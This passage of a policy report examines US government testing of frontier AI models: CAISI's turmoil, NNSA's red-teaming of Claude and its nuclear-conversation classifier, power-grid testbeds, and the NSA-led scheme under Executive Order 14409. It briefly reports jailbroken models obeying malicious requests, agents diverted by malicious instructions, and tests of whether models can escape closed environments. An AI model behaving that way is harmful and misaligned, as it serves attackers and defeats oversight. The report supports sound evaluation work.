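The bill would make CAISI harder to close, but it would not oblige developers to submit their models. It calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, went further. It proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and preparing a plan for mandatory testing in case the voluntary arrangements failed.

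None of the bills that cleared the science committee had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said the bills could be combined into one that would be eligible for a vote in December. That leaves little time, because Democrats take control of Congress in January (TechCentral.ie, *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*). If the House and Senate do not both pass the bill before the new Congress meets, it lapses and its supporters have to start again.

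It would still have a reasonable chance in the new Congress, given the support from both parties. In an October letter, two senators, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, urged the administration to test models more rigorously, including for their ability to escape closed test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

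### Lost directors and unpublished results

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April, and the White House asked him to resign after four days. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If they were right, Burns's experience at Anthropic counted against him in a job that involved overseeing tests of the company's models.

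His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, so his departure may not have been a protest. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the Associated Press reported that the center still had none.

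Until June 2026, CAISI had published some of its assessments. One from autumn 2025 compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

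Businesses can use numbers like these to choose a model. The announcement also quoted Lutnick, who said the report showed that "American AI dominates". His department oversees the testers and also promotes American industry, so readers have some reason to ask whether it would have been as eager to publish a result that favoured DeepSeek.

In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Journal's sources said the halt would last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government early access to their models. White House officials also had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. The center continued to test models internally.

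June is a much better supported date for the halt than August. The Journal described the instruction about a week after Trump signed the order on 2 June, and Transformer also places it in that month. The Associated Press gives no date, but its report that Congress began asking about the halt in August could make it look like an August decision.

The original reason for the halt has since weakened. By the beginning of August, the White House had finished the testing framework the order required, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but CAISI was still not publishing in November. The framework is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say which companies took part.

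### NIST's public testing platform

Meanwhile, another part of NIST was preparing to publish more. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division opened the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data withheld from their developers. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* places the programme under the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, so it is separate from CAISI.

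Outsiders can take part in two ways, according to NIST (2026). A data provider submits an original dataset and a task, and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how the model compares with others on the same data.

The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Performance on them reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. AITE started with results from a single model. NIST (2026) plans to expand AITE to hundreds of tasks over four phases and to publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

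AITE could handle routine standardized testing. But it will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which would not suit a frontier model that its developer wants to release in two weeks. It also cannot replace CAISI's missing reports, because its first tasks cover different abilities.

### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The government made its most important decisions about particular models, including the June export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while CAISI was unable to publish. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. In July, Transformer argued that these decisions had "sidelined" CAISI, which had only a peripheral part in them.

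CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Politico named seven officials as taking part in the first discussions, including Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but none of the seven came from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

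CAISI therefore took part in the technical work, while more senior officials made the decision, which is a normal division of labour. Transformer goes further, claiming that CAISI's results had little influence on the decision. This is plausible but hard to check, because the government published neither the test results nor a full explanation of its decision.

The case is weaker for GPT-5.6, because Transformer gives no comparable account of who met whom. In its documents for the model, OpenAI does not credit CAISI with finding any vulnerabilities, but the center could have reported its findings privately or in classified form, especially after officials told it to stop publishing.

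In August five Democratic senators complained about how the government had handled all three models. They called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a process based on law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Their letter supports the view that companies could not predict what the government would do, but it does not show how much CAISI's tests influenced the government's decisions.

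CAISI has kept a role in testing new models. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review and the process had been productive. The next month a Reuters report published by CNA said CAISI had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. "Sidelined" therefore fairly describes CAISI's place in the decision on Anthropic's models, but it would be misleading if applied to the center's testing.

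### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to the same Reuters report, which relayed an article in The Information. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

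The White House was involved well before this. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

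Critics told the news agency that political appointees might now alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, argued that treating model safety as a national-security matter favours secrecy and would draw attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others expected CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president.

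There is some evidence for both views. Kratsios has publicly supported a larger budget and a permanent legal basis for CAISI, so reporting to him might help it get both. He also said in January that the center should focus on standards, which could leave less room for testing frontier models. Cairncross reportedly helped stop the public assessments, so reporting to him seems unlikely to make CAISI more open. By November the center had neither a larger annual budget nor a permanent director, and it had not resumed publication.

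CAISI could also gain influence but lose independence. If its leaders had worked in the White House in June, they might have been able to explain their Mythos results to the people deciding what to do. But if those people had ignored the results, CAISI would have had no independent way to tell the public.

In June, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, praised the technical ability of the center's staff. OpenAI may want competent testers, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian office, which cannot block a release, over security officials, who might delay one. Its support is therefore good evidence that CAISI is useful to developers, but weaker evidence that the center is strict with them.

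### Borrowing experts in a crisis

Even with $100 million a year, CAISI could not employ every specialist the government might need in an emergency, such as a stolen model, an AI-assisted cyber-attack or an agent spreading across networks. Keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and the people with the most current knowledge mostly work elsewhere. LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the government arrange in advance to borrow specialists.

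Frontier companies employ hundreds of researchers on AI safety and security, who know the newest models best. They are also the hardest people for the government to borrow, because many own shares or stock options that could create a conflict of interest, and few would want to sell them for a few weeks of government work. Their employers may also need them in a crisis. If the crisis involves one of the companies, its own staff would know the most about the model, while a competitor's staff might gain from making it look dangerous.

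Agencies can borrow staff more easily from universities, nonprofits and contractor-run FFRDCs than from companies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies take staff from such organizations temporarily and share the cost of their pay, but it excludes for-profit companies. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research have relevant specialists, as do MITRE and RAND, which run FFRDCs. These specialists are less likely than company staff to hold shares in a developer, but they may know less about models still in development.

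The government already has some experts at CAISI, the national laboratories and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research. They are easier to call on, but their teams are small and overextended. Reassigning them during a crisis would also interrupt their normal testing.

Agencies can hire company staff by other routes, each with a drawback. They can appoint someone as an expert or consultant, but that person cannot do work that regular employees already do. At CAISI this could rule out much of the testing. "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the person's company cannot share the cost, so the person may have to accept a large pay cut.

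All these routes are slow, and even the faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts working in the country.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear its members before a crisis, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. NIST could host the corps, as could the White House, the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Cheaper options are to keep outside experts on retainer or to agree terms with several contractors in advance so that agencies can order work quickly. LawAI expects contracts to fill only some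 of the gaps.

A reserve would help most with sudden, short jobs, such as working out what a stolen model can do. Permanent staff would still have to maintain the tests, choose the reservists and judge their work. CAISI could provide these staff, but its current budget would leave little money for organizing a reserve on top of its regular testing.

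## The US Energy Department laboratories: testing that needs classified and specialist knowledge

CAISI's own staff can measure how well a model writes software or resists a jailbreak. Judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowledge that the US government classifies. The Department of Energy, which designs and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, holds most of that knowledge. It has 17 national laboratories, all but one of them run by contractors.

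The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, looks after the US nuclear arsenal and tries to stop other countries and terrorists from acquiring nuclear weapons. It oversees three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. NNSA also leads the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to *AI*, a Department of Energy page about its national-security work. The department has a coordinating role for chemical and biological threats.

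### What the laboratories already have

The laboratories employ specialists in weapon physics, nuclear materials and the control systems of power plants. Many already hold security clearances, so a test can start without the long wait to obtain them. The specialists also know which steps of a weapons programme skilled people have failed at in the past.

Seven of the laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, research computers that range from a single processor to hundreds of nodes, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. Staff use some of them for red teaming, and the department makes the testbeds available to several other agencies. The department has separate systems for open science, sensitive unclassified information and classified data.

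How much this hardware helps depends on the model. Staff can copy an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, onto a classified machine and ask it anything. They can do the same with a closed model such as Claude only if the developer agrees to install it somewhere the government has approved for classified information. Otherwise they would have to send classified questions to an ordinary commercial server, which the law does not allow.

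In June 2026 NNSA announced the first cloud service approved across its whole organization for secret nuclear-weapons data, built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). It gives staff at distant laboratories and weapons plants the same tools. NNSA listed product design, simulation and data analysis among its uses, but not testing frontier models. A shared cloud could still make it easier to give specialists access to a closed model so they can test it.

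### How secrecy law limits outside testers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them, except what the government has declassified. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have never settled how far the government can enforce this rule against private citizens who work out a design from public sources, but a company that wants government cooperation has little reason to test the question in court.

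The law affects every step of a test. Someone writing a hard question about weapon design has to know where the public literature is wrong or incomplete, and that knowledge is often secret. The marking scheme would also be secret because it would contain the right answer. If the model produced correct design information, its answer could itself be Restricted Data, so the testers would need an approved computer even if their questions were public.

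Grading a model's answers is the hardest part of testing to hand over to a company. A company could ask its model thousands of questions about weapons, but without the secret answers it couldn't tell a working design from one that only sounds plausible. NNSA's experts could, but they couldn't send the company a list of correct answers, because confirming that an answer is right reveals the secret.

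A company or university can employ people with the necessary security clearances, as the contractors that run the weapons laboratories do. But the government has to grant those clearances and approve the computers used for classified work, so an outside tester can carry out all of the testing only in partnership with the government.

The industry has mostly focused on nuclear risks it can study without classified information. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held workshops on nuclear risk with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organization. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts there said it was hard to make progress without deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The workshops therefore covered the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian sites rather than weapon design.

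Even there, secrecy made testing harder. Companies do not know how particular sites are protected, so they struggle to work out realistic attacks, design tests or decide what score should worry them. Other outside testers have chosen subjects that need no secret information. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a test, built with a Washington think tank, of how models answer questions about nuclear policy. The test is useful for officials who might ask a chatbot for advice, but it does not measure whether a model could help build a bomb.

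The Forum's experts also thought that an attacker's main obstacle is getting weapons-grade material rather than learning what to do with it. If they are right, a model could reveal too much knowledge in NNSA's tests without bringing a terrorist group much closer to a weapon. That knowledge might matter more to a state that can already make the material.

### How NNSA tested Claude

NNSA and Anthropic began working together in April 2024. The agency's experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, released the month before, to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

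In this first phase, NNSA wrote the tests, ran them and judged the answers, and Anthropic supplied the model. This arrangement suited the secrecy law because the questions and answers could stay in the secure environment.

After about a year of red teaming, the two sides started building a safeguard. Anthropic describes it as a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. It should let a student ask how a reactor works but flag someone seeking help with a weapon.

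NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to list signs that a conversation might be about weapons development. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into the classifier. This let NNSA share some of its judgement without revealing the secrets behind it.

NNSA and Anthropic then had to check that the classifier worked without sharing NNSA's secrets or the conversations of Anthropic's users. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments and repeated the process.

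### What the accuracy figures mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were close to 300 prompts in total, roughly 220 were harmful and about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

The classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, but 80 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. The true rate could still be nearly 4% (at 95% confidence). Even a low rate matters because real users almost never ask for help with a nuclear weapon. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations about nuclear topics were real attempts, and that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the 100 attempts but also flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1%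 of its warnings would be correct.

The prompts were also artificial, and both they and the classifier were based on NNSA's idea of a worrying conversation. The test therefore shows that Anthropic reproduced NNSA's judgement fairly well, but it is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle an attacker who approaches the subject in a way NNSA had not thought of. Anthropic does not say whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

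Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier therefore seems most useful as a first filter, with a separate check on what it flags.

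In real use, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic does not report how many prompts they tried or how many the classifier missed, so this is only a sign that it works outside the original test.

Most of the public detail about the project comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to present it as a success. Firstpost reported in November 2024 that the company had disclosed none of the findings because of the nature of the work. Anthropic's later account describes the classifier but not how much Claude knew about weapons, how useful NNSA thought that knowledge would be, or whether a newer model did worse than an older one. The project's cost is not public either.

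Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization often critical of AI companies, has called the project "security theater". According to the institute, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

This is a good reason to doubt that Claude could recite a secret design, but it is not a sufficient argument against the project. A model might still help someone by combining public facts, which the Frontier Model Forum's experts worried about in the case of attacks on nuclear sites. NNSA's red teaming was a way to test for this, but the public cannot see the results, so neither Khlaaf nor her opponents can settle the question.

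Khlaaf also asks whether largely unregulated companies should get access to such sensitive information. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is more favourable to the partnership but worries about secrecy. According to Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian account of WIRED's reporting, he said that because the work is classified, outsiders have to put a lot of trust in whoever decides what goes into the classifier. Both NNSA and Anthropic were vague about how much a chatbot could help a bomb-maker.

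Even so, the project changed a product when Anthropic put the classifier into use. Anthropic also promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Nobody has shown publicly that NNSA's red teaming delayed a release or led a company to withdraw a model.

### Lending experts through TRAINS

Laboratory staff can also join tests that another agency organizes. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. The founding members included ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, according to the department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). They included Oak Ridge, Idaho, Pacific Northwest and the three weapons laboratories.

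The other founding members came from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to lend experts and equipment, develop new tests together and carry out joint red teaming. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

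This arrangement uses scarce specialists efficiently. CAISI already has agreements with the leading developers, so a laboratory's chemists or grid engineers can look at a new model without the laboratory negotiating its own agreement. The specialists can help write questions or judge answers while CAISI's engineers handle elicitation, and CAISI does not have to hire a specialist for every danger a model might pose.

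The Pacific Northwest laboratory sent the taskforce Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist who led a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before companies deployed them, according to PNNL (2024). She and Hodas had other responsibilities at the laboratory, so they probably worked on the taskforce only part-time.

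It is also unclear how much testing the members do. NIST says that evaluators from across government "may participate" in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback, which could mean anything from weeks of red teaming to comments on a draft. It does not say which laboratories have worked on which models. TRAINS depends on CAISI, so a developer that stops cooperating with CAISI could leave the laboratories without a model to test. Since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, outsiders have had little chance to see what the laboratories contributed.

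### Testing AI for the power grid

The Energy Department also wants to know whether the AI that power companies use is reliable and hard to attack, so some of its laboratories' AI testing has little to do with frontier models. The department's cyber-security office, CESER, has opened two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore, but only the second is much help in evaluating frontier models.

The first, Mjölnir, opened in April 2026. A utility or supplier uploads a model it uses to plan or run the grid, then tests attacks on it. The results show how easily an attacker could make the model behave wrongly or reveal private data, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Users can also compare models to see which best withstands the attacks.

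Mjölnir therefore treats the AI model as the target of an attack. Such testing is useful to a company choosing software, and FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* notes that AI systems in important workflows are attractive targets. But the testing doesn't show whether a frontier model could help someone attack the grid. The developer of a closed model also wouldn't normally let a utility upload a copy.

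Stormbreaker, which followed in July 2026, comes closer to frontier testing. It evaluates language models and AI agents in simulated power systems and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Users can test how well an agent defends or attacks such a system, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

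Ordinary benchmarks give different models the same fixed set of tasks. Stormbreaker's users can instead keep the model the same and change one other thing, such as its instructions, its tools or the network it works on. CESER calls this configuration transfer. If an agent fails with one set of tools and succeeds with another, the first result reflected the tools, not the limits of the model. Testers can thus directly measure how much elicitation matters.

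The other method, limit discovery, makes a scenario harder and harder until the model fails. Testers learn little from a test once every new model passes it, and limit discovery takes longer to reach that point. It also shows operators how complicated a job the model can handle before a person needs to take over.

The UK AI Security Institute's "Cooling Tower" range has a similar purpose, and the institute has published which models completed it. CESER has described Stormbreaker's methods but named no models and gave no results when it announced the testbed. It invited utilities, laboratories and others to get in touch, so it presumably saw Stormbreaker more as a service for the energy industry than as a check on new models before release.

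Oak Ridge National Laboratory has had a Center for AI Security Research since 2023. Its researchers study how attackers can fool or manipulate AI systems and what harm could follow, starting with cyber security, biometrics, the analysis of maps and satellite images, and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of this is closer to Mjölnir than to NNSA's work on Claude, because its purpose is to find out whether people can trust an AI system they use. But the center's staff have skills that are also needed to test frontier models, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave.

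A government that counts all of this as capacity to test frontier models would overestimate what it has. The power-grid work has produced useful tools and trained staff, but neither can replace a team that gets new models before release and knows how to bring out their full abilities.

### Competing missions and slow work

Testing other people's AI models is a small part of what the laboratories do. NNSA also wants to use AI to speed up simulations of nuclear weapons and shorten the time needed to design and build them. It wants AI to help detect secret weapons programmes abroad, too. Testing and these other projects may all need the same physicists.

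The pull became stronger in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The department has announced $293 million in competitive funding for 26 scientific challenges, more than 29 times CAISI's yearly budget. More than a third of the challenges concern the nuclear industry, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, so they are likely to attract some of the people who could test models for nuclear risk. A laboratory director who had to choose between this money and a few weeks of red teaming for another agency would readily choose the money.

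The laboratories' AI teams are also small, as LawAI noted. The project with Anthropic is consistent with this, since NNSA supplied the nuclear knowledge while the company's staff built the classifier and generated the test prompts. That may have been the quickest way to get a safeguard, but a government that also relied on the developer for elicitation could miss abilities the developer had not looked for.

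Working with a laboratory can take a long time. A company usually needs a formal agreement that the department approves, and its software needs separate approval before it can handle classified information. About 16 months passed between the first tests of Claude in April 2024 and the announcement of the classifier in August 2025 (also covered in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). By then Anthropic had moved on to its Claude 4 models. Neither side has said how much of this time went on paperwork, and the work included a year of red teaming, so it would be unfair to blame contracting for the whole delay.

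The delay does less harm to the classifier than to the tests, because a classifier built with one version of Claude can monitor conversations with the next. A finding that Claude 3 Sonnet was safe, however, would have been of little use once people were using a much more capable model. To keep up, NNSA needs questions and approved machines ready before a model arrives. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden told the department to work towards this within 120 days, with automated tests that staff could update regularly, a way for experts to probe models by hand, and computers that could run both secret and public tests. The public cannot check how much of this NNSA has built.

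### Laboratories as testers and customers

The laboratories increasingly depend on the companies whose models they may have to test. Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore has made Claude available to about 10,000 scientists and other staff. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

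Anthropic wants to expand its work with the department under the Genesis Mission. In its announcement, the company cites the nuclear classifier and the use of Claude at Livermore as past projects. Using a safety project as a reference for further cooperation is not improper, but it gives both sides a reason to want the safety work to look successful.

These partnerships also create security risks. The most sensitive weapons systems run on closed networks, but much of the AI work takes place on less protected ones. CSIS warns that a spy looking for a company's unreleased model on those less protected networks could also come across information about nuclear work. Every new company or cloud service that connects to the laboratories gives intruders another possible way in.

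The laboratories' main safeguard against conflicts of interest is their legal status as FFRDCs. The rules for FFRDCs bar them from using privileged access to compete with private firms, and require them to act objectively in the public interest and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsoring department. Their staff do not receive shares in a developer in return for a favorable result. NNSA, not Anthropic, also made the final decision on whether the classifier's labels were correct.

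These rules should stop a laboratory from using a developer's secrets to build a rival product. They are less suited to cases where a laboratory does not want to compete with a developer but relies on its model for everyday research. A critical finding could then damage a relationship that benefits thousands of the laboratory's scientists, even if no tester has a financial stake. Separating the staff who buy AI tools from those who test them would help, as would letting outside reviewers with security clearances check the laboratory's conclusions.

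There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a finding to please a developer. But there is also no good evidence that the safeguards work for frontier models, because the laboratories have published almost no findings to compare with another tester's. NNSA could not release its questions, but it could probably say how many models it has tested, how many have caused concern and whether the developers have fixed the problems. That would at least show outsiders whether NNSA ever tells a developer about a problem.

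A laboratory's legal form also cannot protect its tests from a dispute between a developer and the president. By early March 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Such an order could also end safety tests, since testers have to use a model to test it.

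In August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the broader restrictions on government use, but in September an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The California ruling matters more for the Energy Department because it is not part of the Pentagon. It is still unclear whether NNSA ever stopped testing Claude and, if so, whether it has resumed.

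## US plans to move frontier testing to the NSA or a laboratory

In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, the deciding role in a new scheme for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. That scheme is in force, unlike three proposals that would bring in laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists wants existing research centers to check the NSA's work, and it has also proposed a new AI laboratory for the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to run compulsory tests.

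### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials.

The agencies start by building a classified benchmark of cyber capability and setting a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, helps to design the scheme, but the director does not have to consult it at this point.

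A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The access period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although Breaking Defense (2026) described it as the 30 days before publication.

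Earlier wording would have set a 90-day review. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter 30-day period because companies could fit it around their other pre-release work, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that the scheme should apply only to models that are a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute allows several weeks for a deep round of testing, so 30 days is enough for one round if the tests are ready, but it leaves little time for the developer to fix a problem and the testers to check the fix.

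The order covers only cyber capability, so CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories still have to test for biological, chemical and nuclear risks under their own arrangements. The order also provides no new money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have to build the benchmark.

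Developers take part in the scheme voluntarily, and the order forbids using it to create a compulsory licence. Breaking Defense notes, however, that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. In practice, the NSA can benchmark any model on the market but needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release.

Developers have other reasons to cooperate. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 began only ten days after Trump signed the order. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies probably went along with the government's informal reviews that summer because resisting would have been worse for them. She is guessing at their motives, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose access to foreign customers would have good reason to think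 this way.

### How far the government has carried it out

Companies were submitting models before the scheme had any written rules. By 24 June, OpenAI, Google and others had done so, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them, according to Hale (2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

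The White House has kept the framework private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) observed that the order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. An official replied that the government does not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified. At a meeting in early August, company representatives could read the final text but not scan or photograph it.

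Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore comes from people who attended such meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. The government must keep the models in high-security environments, restrict which employees can use them and log who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. The White House encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to change it.

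The framework leaves out open models, which is a serious gap in a scheme for testing before release. If testers find a problem in a closed model after launch, the developer can add filters or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open model from everyone who has copied it.

In September it was still unclear how a company should approach the government, who would review its model and which models counted. One source told Axios that officials were in effect relying on developers to know when they were building a new frontier model. Companies that had not attended the briefings knew even less, and some in the industry worried that these companies would stay out of the scheme as a result, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

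It is also unclear how much the government has used the new procedure. In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was talking to developers, but he did not confirm that any had given it an unreleased model or that the scheme was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review before its September release, so the government has reviewed at least one important model since finishing the framework. But no one has publicly confirmed that the NSA director designated Astra, or any other model, as covered.

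The scheme may soon change. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, must report within 120 days of its October launch on subjects including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Six companies that signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Those auditors will work for the companies, so their audits cannot replace the government's own tests.

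### The NSA as judge and customer

The NSA is a sensible choice for some frontier testing because its staff know how real attacks succeed, and many of the details are secret. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark also keeps foreign governments from learning which exploits the United States can detect.

De Mooy objects that almost nobody outside the executive branch can check the results. The order does not require an unclassified report to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She suggests a compromise based on export controls. The government has long published thresholds for those controls, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish a rough measure of computing power or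 capability so developers know when to expect a review.

The NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. Kosiba said the agency was seeking "access to all the models", partly to acquire new AI technology faster. Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar* reports that senior NSA officials argued they needed Anthropic's Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. Current and former officials said the government was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

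The ability that makes a model dangerous also makes it valuable to the NSA. The agency might treat a developer leniently to keep access to its models, or prefer to have a powerful model to itself for longer. Neither has been publicly reported, but secrecy would make either hard to detect.

### Existing research centers as assessors

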